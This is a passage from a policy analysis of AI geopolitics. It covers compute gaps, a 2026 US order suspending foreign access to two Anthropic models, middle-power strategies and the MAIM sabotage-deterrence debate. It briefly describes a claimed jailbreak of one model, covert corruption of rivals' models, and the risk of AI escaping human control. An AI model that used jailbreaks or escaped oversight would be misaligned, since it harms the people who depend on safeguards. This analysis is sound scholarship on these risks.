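The model counts and computing shares come from Segal, the index scores from Tom's Hardware, and the Chinese and British investment figures from Stanford University's AI Index. The investment figures leave out government money, which makes China look weaker than it is. Segal's figures put American computing power at five times China's. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 times, so the gap may have grown, though the two sources may not count the same chips.

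Segal calls the AI world bipolar, though it is close to unipolar if judged by chips and money alone. China still counts as a pole because it makes its own models and (weaker) chips and has a large army to use them, and because no other state can plan its security without considering what Chinese AI can do. Segal describes a comprehensive Chinese plan to move civilian technology into the armed forces. The American military used Anthropic's Claude in its operations against Iran, even while the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

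No other power is close to being a third AI pole. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to become strong in one part of the industry, such as data centres, energy or talent. The Netherlands already makes the essential chip machines, Taiwan most of the best chips, and South Korea much of their memory. This gives them bargaining power, but they have no AI of their own that could replace American or Chinese models if access ended, as some American customers abroad discovered in June 2026. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and uses AI-guided drones in Ukraine, so it may be a pole in the general sense, but not in AI.

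Power is most dispersed when measured by military use. Ukraine, Russia and Israel have all used AI in war, mostly in narrower systems that guide drones or suggest targets. A middle power with recent combat experience may therefore get more out of an older model than a richer state gets out of a new one. But such a state is hardly a pole, because its advantage lasts only while others supply its models and chips.

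So far, frontier AI has been copied quickly, but the number of powers is still small, and the copying has not increased the number of pairs of great powers that could fight.

### Why a short lag can leave states far apart

A lag measures when a state gets a capability, but how much of it the state can use depends on computing power. Suppose China had a model as good as the best American one but only a sixteenth of America's computing power. It could run one copy for every 16 American ones to write software, search for weaknesses in networks or test ideas for the next model. For a small state with a few hundred chips, the ratio would be in the thousands.

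An average lag can also understate the gap on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 scored a third better than GLM-5.2 on the 41 browser flaws but scored zero on the most serious kind of break-in. If a war depends on whether one side can do a particular difficult task, a rival that is six months behind on average may be unable to do it.

A six-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. To keep the ratio constant, the rival would have to shorten its lag as fast as the doubling time shrinks. It might manage this, because followers can also use AI to speed up their research, and they gain more from distilling a better model. But Segal notes that if models begin to improve themselves, an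 advantage in computing power could widen the gap until middle powers can never close it. Developers can also keep their best models private for a while, which gives them a lead that public measurements don't include.

A constant lag doesn't by itself create the bargaining model's motive for preventive war, because the leader's advantage isn't shrinking if its rival stays six months behind, however quickly the rival copies each model. The danger comes from capabilities that give a state an advantage only until its rival has them too. If the first state able to disable an enemy's air defences by cyber attack has six months before its rival can do the same, it knows roughly when its advantage will end, as the German generals did in 1914. Faster progress would bring these temporary advantages closer together, and each would give a government only a few months to decide whether to attack.

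## The American suspension of foreign access to two AI models in June 2026

A government that uses AI through a foreign company's servers can lose access to it much faster than a rival can copy it. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

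### The order and its reach

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system with different safeguards, according to National Law Review. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with restrictions on cybersecurity tasks. It offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those restrictions, to a much smaller group. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that less than two weeks before the order, the company had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

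Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Earlier controls had restricted chips and the tools for making them. National Law Review calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

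The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But customers of all nationalities shared the same cloud service, and the company could not check anyone's nationality in real time. Many customers also reached the models through other software, which passed on requests automatically. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The disputed reasons

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that a well-known figure had claimed on X two days earlier to have defeated Fable 5's controls.

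Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, already public weaknesses that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that outside testers, including the American government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

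The government said much less in public. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who wrote that national security mattered more than a company's revenue or stock-market valuation. Anthropic conceded in its own statement that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, which supports a stronger case for the order. A government that waited for proof of harm might act only after a foreign intelligence service had used such a jailbreak.

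Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, and outsiders could not check the government's evidence. A jailbreak is also a poor explanation for the order's terms. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and a way around Fable 5's safeguards does not explain a ban on Mythos 5, which already lacked some of those safeguards. A nationality rule makes more sense if the government wanted to keep the underlying capability from other states, though this is an inference from the order's scope.

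Retaliation is another possible motive. The government had put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist during a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But LBC reports that the dispute was showing signs of easing when the order arrived, and the timing alone does not establish a connection.

OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, that month. Winter-Levy and his co-authors first write that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company, and later that it barred a public release. The first wording suggests informal pressure and the second an order, so the evidence for a formal ban is weaker here than in Anthropic's case.

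The government later removed both restrictions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the controls on Anthropic's models had been lifted by 8 September, so the suspension lasted less than three months.

### Access that a supplier can withdraw

How easily a state can lose an AI capability depends on where the model runs and who owns the chips. The first row of the table describes what happened in June. The other rows are inferences from how software and hardware work.

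| What a state has | Who could take it away | How quickly | What the state would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on a foreign company's servers | The company or its government | Hours | Whatever other models it can still reach |
| Open weights on rented foreign chips | The owner of the data centre or its government | Hours or days | The weights, but no chips to run them |
| Open weights on its own chips | Nobody, though a supplier could refuse new chips | Years | An ageing model |
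| Its own frontier model, trained on imported chips | Nobody, though a supplier could refuse new chips | Years | The model and the skills to improve it |

Suppliers had withheld other technology during wars. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes how Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships in Crimea in 2022 lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. In 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. Segal warns that AI companies could also cut off weaker states in their own disputes over taxes or content rules.

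Buying from two companies offers little protection against losing access if both are subject to the same government. In June 2026, a foreign customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced restrictions on each company's newest models.

A state cannot rely on a capability in a dispute with a government that can remove it in an evening. It may still use the capability against others, but only while that government allows it. The fifteen countries that gained access to Mythos therefore did not necessarily gain the power that goes with it.

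Americans lost both models too, as did companies whose products relied on them, so the episode is not evidence that the United States could cut off foreigners alone with little disruption at home. That disruption probably discourages repeated use of such orders. It would shrink if AI companies began to check nationality, as Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted they would. Users lost only the advantage of the suspended models over the best ones they could still reach, and a cut-off does more harm when that advantage is larger.

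### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the *frontier premium*. They combine it with the speed of frontier progress to produce four scenarios. They define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large premium, and the names of the other three suggest how they fit the remaining combinations. The last column is an inference from what a state needs to become a pole.

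| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Could new poles form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Very unlikely, and China might stop being an AI pole |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Perhaps one, if a coalition invested together for many years |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Perhaps, among large economies that reorganise quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Yes, over decades, though AI would be only part of the reason |

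In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Extra computing power brings large gains, developers find ways to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese systems then grows quickly. As models become much better than Mythos at cyber and military tasks, security agencies press to limit who can use them. A middle power that makes an essential component might bargain for access, but it would still need the seller's consent.

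The main difference in Tiered Access is that slow progress gives followers more time. Suppose a coalition takes four years to build a model as good as today's best. It finishes with a quarter of the leader's capability if that capability doubles every two years, but only 1/256 if it doubles every six months. A large premium would still let the United States sort its customers into tiers, and allies with good access would have little reason to pay for a rival model.

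In Transform or Die, almost any state can obtain a model close to the best one, so power goes to those that change their companies, ministries and armies fastest. The European Union and India each have enough people and industry to become a pole this way. But both would need far more chips, and the United States and China might reorganise just as quickly.

Adopt for Advantage is closest to the gradual spread of general-purpose technologies that Jeffrey Ding described. New poles could form as large economies grew, and no supplier could stop them by withholding one model.

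In late 2026, progress is fast and the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months, which puts the world somewhere between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die. Winter-Levy and his co-authors accept that the world could move from one scenario to another, and that their two variables are not fully independent. For example, heavy spending on computing power could both speed up progress and widen the premium.

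Even with a large premium, the leader may not restrict access. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that the decision also depends on what makes AI valuable. If the value is mainly military, a great power can lock down its systems and lose little. If it is mainly economic, the leader benefits only by spreading AI through its own economy and ideally those of its allies, which conflicts with strict secrecy. This conflict may help explain why the June order did not last, since it applied a security rule to a commercial product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people used.

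### Five strategies for middle powers

**Sovereign models.** A state can train its own models. South Korea supports several competing groups of companies, and its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Brookings considers this impressive for the money spent, but the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese systems. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* calls national models the more secure route to access but says catching up would probably cost too much for any one middle power. National models also run mostly on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it is exposed to American export rules.

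Several states can share the cost of a frontier model. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded a week after the June order, the Carnegie fellow estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the capital spending that five American companies plan for 2026. According to Reed, who interviewed him, Leicht thinks it probably won't happen. One obstacle is that each member can do better by leaving. In the Hindustan Times article *Digital swing states*, Anirudh Suri proposes a partnership of India, France and Japan with a shared reserve of computing power. He acknowledges that middle powers often seek separate deals, as they did over American tariffs.

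**Supply-chain leverage.** A state can make itself hard to cut off by supplying something the leader needs. The Netherlands has the strongest position because ASML has a monopoly on advanced chipmaking machines. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends such specialisation as one of four approaches, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider it valuable in almost every scenario. Building such a position takes decades of investment; Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. However, a threat to stop supplies would hurt the state's own companies and invite retaliation. American rules also reach some foreign-made equipment that uses American technology, so the Dutch government does not fully control exports of ASML's machines.

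A state can buy or download good models and concentrate on adopting them quickly and well. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) recommends this for Britain and Canada, because a model near the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. The state does not have to train a frontier model, but it must pay to retrain staff and reorganise public services. As adoption succeeds, the state also becomes more dependent on its supplier, because workers learn one company's system and data accumulates inside it. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* also favours adoption, but treats guaranteeing access as an unsolved problem.

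A state can align with a supplier, offering loyalty in return for access. Forethought suggests that liberal democracies help the United States compete with China and make sure they receive frontier AI and military technology in return. It also asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States refused. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites Britain as a warning, because the United States used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation. The June order is further, direct evidence of the risk because it exempted no ally.

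Middle powers can combine these strategies at moderate cost, and the cheapest combination is adoption with open-weight models as a backup. But only sovereign or pooled models, which are the most expensive options, could give a middle power AI capability comparable to the two leaders'.

### Brookings and Rachman on collective action

Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve real freedom of choice if they act together, without having to match the United States or China. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country controlled its own applications. They would keep buying American technology and using cheap Chinese models where these were safe.

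The coalition would concentrate on AI for physical systems such as power grids, railways and hospitals, where American companies are less established. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robot installations in 2024, so Brookings wants the coalition to avoid competing on price. The coalition would sell to customers who care more about which country's laws govern the operator than about price, such as a water company that will not accept a Chinese controller, even a cheap one.

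Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible public programmes could provide tens of billions. It hopes government purchasing can fill part of the gap. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1% of that to the coalition's products would give the coalition €20 billion a year in sales, twice the total public funding on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Firm orders helped Airbus, the European aircraft maker, succeed. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product, never produced a competitor to the American companies.

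American pressure could prevent such a coalition from forming. The EU, Japan and South Korea have signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. The draft was aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could cover an independent coalition of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

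Gideon Rachman was much more sceptical in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). He argued that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, at a summit he found inconsequential and chilling.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist whom Drezner quotes in *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, gives a reason for similar pessimism. During the Cold War, Egypt, India and Yugoslavia could bargain for aid because each superpower valued their allegiance. Beckley thinks today's two leading powers compete within a single world economy and have more ways to put pressure on everyone else. In his view, middle powers attract attention because they are exposed rather than strong. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial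 Intelligence* likewise says AI may widen the gap between middle and great powers.

The present evidence favours the sceptics. Brookings' own figures show how far the available money falls short, and the EU has reduced its public commitment to the gigafactories since early 2025. Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* does find that technology agreements among middle powers are rising rapidly, but agreements are easy to sign, and German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* finds no common movement behind them. Brookings has shown that a coalition has the resources to act, but not that its members will commit them.

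### Would more independent AI powers make war less likely?

The Brookings plan would create another supplier of AI, but not necessarily another great power. To become one, a coalition that runs its hospitals and railways on its own models would still need an army, a common command and a willingness to fight. No modern case shows how an additional AI power affects the risk of war, so both sides infer their conclusions from theory and older history.

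Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, argues that spreading leverage evenly among countries reduces the risk of hegemony and monopoly. An independent supplier could also remove a motive for war between smaller states. Suppose a middle power has a 0.50 chance of defeating a neighbour while it can use a foreign model and a 0.40 chance without it, and expects to lose access in the next period. With the earlier values (*d* = 0.9 and *c* = 1), *p*₁ − *dp*₂ is 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14. This is above the threshold of 0.11, so the state attacks while it still has the model. If a second supplier would keep its chance at 0.45, the figure falls to 0.095, which is below the threshold, and the state has no reason to attack early.

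The second supplier also makes the middle power harder to restrain. The United States could press Britain hard over Suez because Britain had nowhere else to turn. An American threat to withdraw AI would not stop an ally's attack if the ally could use a European model instead. Restraint matters because quarrels among lesser powers can spread. War on the Rocks' *Mind the Middle Powers* lists Serbia and Austria-Hungary in 1914 and the division of Korea among the local conflicts that drew in great powers.

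A coalition that became a third pole would make a monopoly harder to achieve and reduce what a leader could gain by attacking a single rival. But it would also bring the dangers of a tripolar system, above all two-against-one alliances. It is unknown whether these dangers would outweigh the benefits.

Another supplier would probably make the system more stable as long as existing alliances survived, because it would reduce dependence without adding a military rival. Instability is more likely if middle powers seek independence because they no longer trust the country that protects them. American guarantees helped persuade Germany and Japan not to build nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* suggests that Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey could now develop their own. There is no evidence that the June order moved any of them closer to doing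 so, but repeated cut-offs would give them another reason to doubt American promises.

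## The proposal to deter an AI monopoly by threatening sabotage

A state that fears depending on a rival's AI could try to stop the rival before it gains a lasting lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) based a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They argued that if a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make the bid. They called this form of deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

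*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But under MAIM, a state threatens to respond to a project that has not yet harmed anyone, rather than to an attack, which is hard to mistake. This makes MAIM closer to Israel's strikes on nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria.

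Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM partly describes the present, because they consider AI projects already fairly easy to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. It adds that a state might attack a rival's project for fear that the rival would lose control of its system, a motive that nuclear programmes did not create in the same form.

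### What the threat requires

Rivals must be able to see the project. This is easiest while frontier training needs enormous data centres, whose buildings and power lines show up in satellite pictures. The pictures don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions, though Hendrycks and his co-authors also count on spies and hackers. Large data centres may also become unnecessary. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run.

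Rivals must also judge how close the project is to success. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advise the American president on a reported Chinese programme to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They learn that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, but not whether the programme will work. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but AI has no comparable measure. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

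The lack of a clear threshold also makes an attack hard to time. Suppose a government needs one month to confirm a warning and another to prepare an attack. If the clearest sign of danger, a rival's AI starting to improve itself, appears only six weeks before the rival gains a decisive lead, the attack comes too late. The government could act on an earlier sign, such as the size of a data centre, but many ordinary projects would show it too.

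False alarms could therefore outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but also raise the alarm over 10% of harmless programmes. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states should agree in advance which projects are destabilising and allow inspections, possibly by AI systems that check a project without revealing its secrets. That would help, but rivals willing to open their most valuable laboratories to each other would already have much of the trust that MAIM is supposed to replace.

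A state that has identified a dangerous project must be able to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes possible attacks that escalate from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of a model to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that training needs. Iran's bombing of Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that missiles and drones can reach data centres. But these were commercial sites in small states without nuclear weapons, and an attack on a leading laboratory in the United States or China would be far riskier.

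Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attacks as a last resort and expect covert sabotage or cyberattacks to be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that these methods will keep working. They think well-funded projects with government support may become very hard to hack, and that AI could help guards catch insiders who attempt sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

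MAIM thus depends on each side leaving its projects open to attack. Other proposals would reduce that vulnerability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter hostile AI, whoever is ahead. The online essay *To MAIM or not to MAIM* proposes spreading important infrastructure over many places, eventually including other planets, so that it is harder to destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They could count interceptors, but a government cannot easily promise to leave its computer networks insecure, because criminals and spies would use the same weaknesses.

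Finally, the victim's retaliation has to stay limited. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and making the steps of escalation clear beforehand. Even if few people died, a government that had staked its future on a project might still treat its loss as an act of war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks threats of preventive war are the wrong foundation and prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

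Secret sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it also deters less, because a developer whose training run fails for no apparent reason may blame its own engineers and try again. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state may enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win a war, and Fearon identified this kind of disagreement about relative strength as a cause of war.

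### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to reach AGI before anyone else, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs behind such a race, if true, are also reasons not to run it. They did not defend the beliefs themselves.

A supporter of the race must believe that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the new AI would have to be able to overcome other states' nuclear deterrents. The supporter must also believe that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival.

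If China and Russia hold the same beliefs, an American project threatens their survival, and they have reason to attack before it is complete. They could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman found only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the second belief. The state might hide the project, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a close race that the state itself may lose.

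The same reasoning applies to control of the finished system. An AI able to defeat a superpower's military would also endanger the state that built it if it escaped control, and a sudden jump in capability would leave little time to notice a problem. Even if the system obeyed, whoever commanded it could use it against opponents at home. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end liberal democracy in the United States.

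The argument is strongest against someone who is sure of both beliefs. Fearon, in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, states have less reason to race and less reason to attack a rival that does. The argument also does not apply to most AI development, which companies and governments pursue for ordinary commercial and military purposes. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can seek a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence. But a rival looking at that state's data centres may not be able to tell the difference.

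They conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and races only if it expects others to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND instead model it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Which dilemma applies depends on what a state expects from racing alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is always the better choice. If it is worth only 3, because of the danger of war or loss of control, a state does better to hold back as long as it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race.

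MAIM can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If racing alone is worth 5 when the project survives and 2 when a rival disables it, its average value falls below 4, the value of mutual restraint, once the chance of sabotage exceeds one in three. The threat can therefore deter racing even if sabotage is not certain. This result assumes that the racing state knows about and believes the threat, and that its rivals do not attack states that are holding back.

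### The third risk in a race

Rendall and colleagues add to this argument by separating three dangers of racing: a state may lose to its rival, it may provoke a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI. Arms races have always involved the first two, while the third could leave every competitor worse off. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers' agreement is not independent support.

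They expect a race to leave less time for safety research, make cooperation between the United States and China harder, and tempt developers to loosen restrictions. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Hendrycks and his co-authors share the concern, and warned that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

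The disagreement is therefore about the remedy. A threat of sabotage may keep states from starting a dangerous project, but a state that starts one anyway has reason to hide it and to finish quickly before its rivals act. Secrecy keeps out independent experts who might notice a fault, and haste leaves less time to correct it, so if deterrence fails, the threat could make the third danger worse.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether a race for superintelligence has begun. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear arms race nor any clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They argue that American companies and officials have promoted the idea of a race, but that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in one, since it has allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If they are right, an open American threat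 to attack Chinese laboratories could help start the race it is meant to prevent.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

The most detailed study of this question comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AGI to be unlikely. They also find such a war more likely when a state is trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when states are trying to stop a rival from gaining one.

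A low probability of attack is reassuring, but it also means that a state tempted to race may not take MAIM's threat seriously. MAIM is meant to work before any state has a monopoly. If the threat fails and one state gains a monopoly, the world enters the period that Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous, in which the leader has a strong weapon and knows that others are working to copy it.

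RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists its four main variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how these variables combine. Suppose a government's rival has a 40% chance of gaining a monopoly, and an attack would reduce this to 10%. The attack would do the government 1 unit of harm through lost trade and minor retaliation, and a general war would do 50. If the government puts the harm from a monopoly at 10, the attack prevents 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm on average, so the government gains from attacking only if the risk of general war is below (3 − 1) / 50 = 4%. If it thinks a monopoly would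 be as bad as a general war, the attack prevents 15 units, and it would accept a risk of up to 28%. If it also expects to fight this rival eventually, a war now adds less than 50 units to the harm it already expects, so it would accept an even higher risk.

Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter a great deal. Clark sees a trap, because informing leaders about powerful AI may make them more willing to use force. MAIM has the same difficulty. Leaders will not make a convincing threat to stop superintelligence if they think it is science fiction, but if they take it seriously enough to make the threat, they may also carry it out too soon.

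Rendall and colleagues think disbelief is still the more common attitude. Superintelligence remains theoretical, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A race could also lead to war by raising tension over Taiwan and its chip industry.

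In *Superpowers and AGI*, a September report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Jacob Stokes wrote that the United States should consider extreme measures if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. These included preventive strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, though he said the United States should also weigh the risk of escalation. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that critics widely called the idea reckless and that no attack had taken place.

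Deterrence under MAIM is mutual, so it requires the United States to accept that China may disable an American bid for dominance. If the plan were to stop only China's project, a Chinese government that held back would have no assurance that the United States would do the same.

### What changes with three or more powers

With five AI powers instead of two, a state that bids for dominance has four rivals that could stop it instead of one. This seems to strengthen the threat of sabotage, since any of them might act. But each rival would also prefer another to take the risk, a form of the buck-passing that Waltz expected among several powers.

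Suppose one attack is enough to stop the project, and the attacker loses a fifth of what each rival would lose from a monopoly. A lone rival will attack. If there are several and they cannot coordinate, each has no reason to prefer attacking or waiting when the chance that nobody else attacks is one in five, because its average loss is then the same either way. If *k* rivals each attack with the same probability *p*, this means (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) = 0.2. With two rivals, *p* is 80%, and the chance that neither attacks is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With four, *p* drops to about 42%, and the chance that nobody attacks rises to about 12%.

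More powers also mean more false alarms. Each of *n* powers watches the *n* − 1 others, so together they make *n*(*n* − 1) judgements a year. The table uses the 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, and its third column assumes that all the programmes are harmless.

| Powers | Judgements per year | Chance of at least one false alarm | Chance that nobody stops a real bid |
|---|---|---|---|
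| 2 | 2 | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 47% | 4% |
| 5 | 20 | 88% | 12% |

Extra powers increase both kinds of error. These figures exaggerate the false alarms somewhat, because governments that see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, and an alarm need not lead to an attack. Buck-passing gets worse as the consequences of attacking become more serious for the attacker. If attacking would be half as bad for a state as a rival's monopoly, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two rivals and about 40% with four. Those odds might tempt a state considering a bid for monopoly. So the number of powers would matter little if a cyberattack with few consequences for the attacker were enough to stop a project, and much more if stopping it took missiles.

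An attack on one power may also help a third. Suppose state A is 6 months from a decisive lead, C is 9 months away and B is 12. If B delays A by a year, C takes the lead, and B has postponed the first monopoly by only three months. C therefore has a reason to encourage B to attack A. To gain more time, B would have to attack C as well, and might then face retaliation from both while a power that had attacked nobody moved ahead. This problem doesn't arise with only two powers, because a successful attack removes the attacker's one serious competitor.

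An attacker is harder to identify when there are several suspects. In a two-power world, a government that loses a project to sabotage can be fairly sure who did it. With five powers it has four suspects, and if its investigators are right 80% of the time, one retaliation in five would hit an innocent state. A power could even disguise its attack as a rival's to start a fight between that rival and the victim. The chance of escaping blame makes sabotage less risky for the attacker, which strengthens the threat to a racing state but also makes sabotage of harmless projects harder to deter.

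The states able to sabotage a project may far outnumber the poles. A state could disrupt someone else's frontier model with skilled hackers, a recruited employee or a few missiles, even if it has no such model itself. Middle powers that cannot realistically build superintelligence would lose from anyone's monopoly, and open-weight models are making some hacking skills easier to acquire. MAIM could therefore give these states more influence over the leading powers than their own AI industries do. But they are also more exposed to retaliation, especially if the state they attack provides their AI or their protection.

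A group of powers could reduce these problems by agreeing on who watches which projects and acting together. Governments that considered striking nuclear programmes often looked for partners but usually failed to find them. They might find partners more easily over AI if everyone stood to lose from a single winner. In a system of three powers, however, the third would have to choose between helping one rival stop the other and staying out while the two weakened each other.

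### What changes when rivals copy quickly

Katzke and Futerman's first condition for a decisive advantage is a sudden jump that rivals cannot match. If rivals can copy each advance within months, a monopoly is less likely to form, and they have less reason to attack before a breakthrough, as in the earlier bargaining example. Espionage can have the same effect, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect it to make any lead short-lived.

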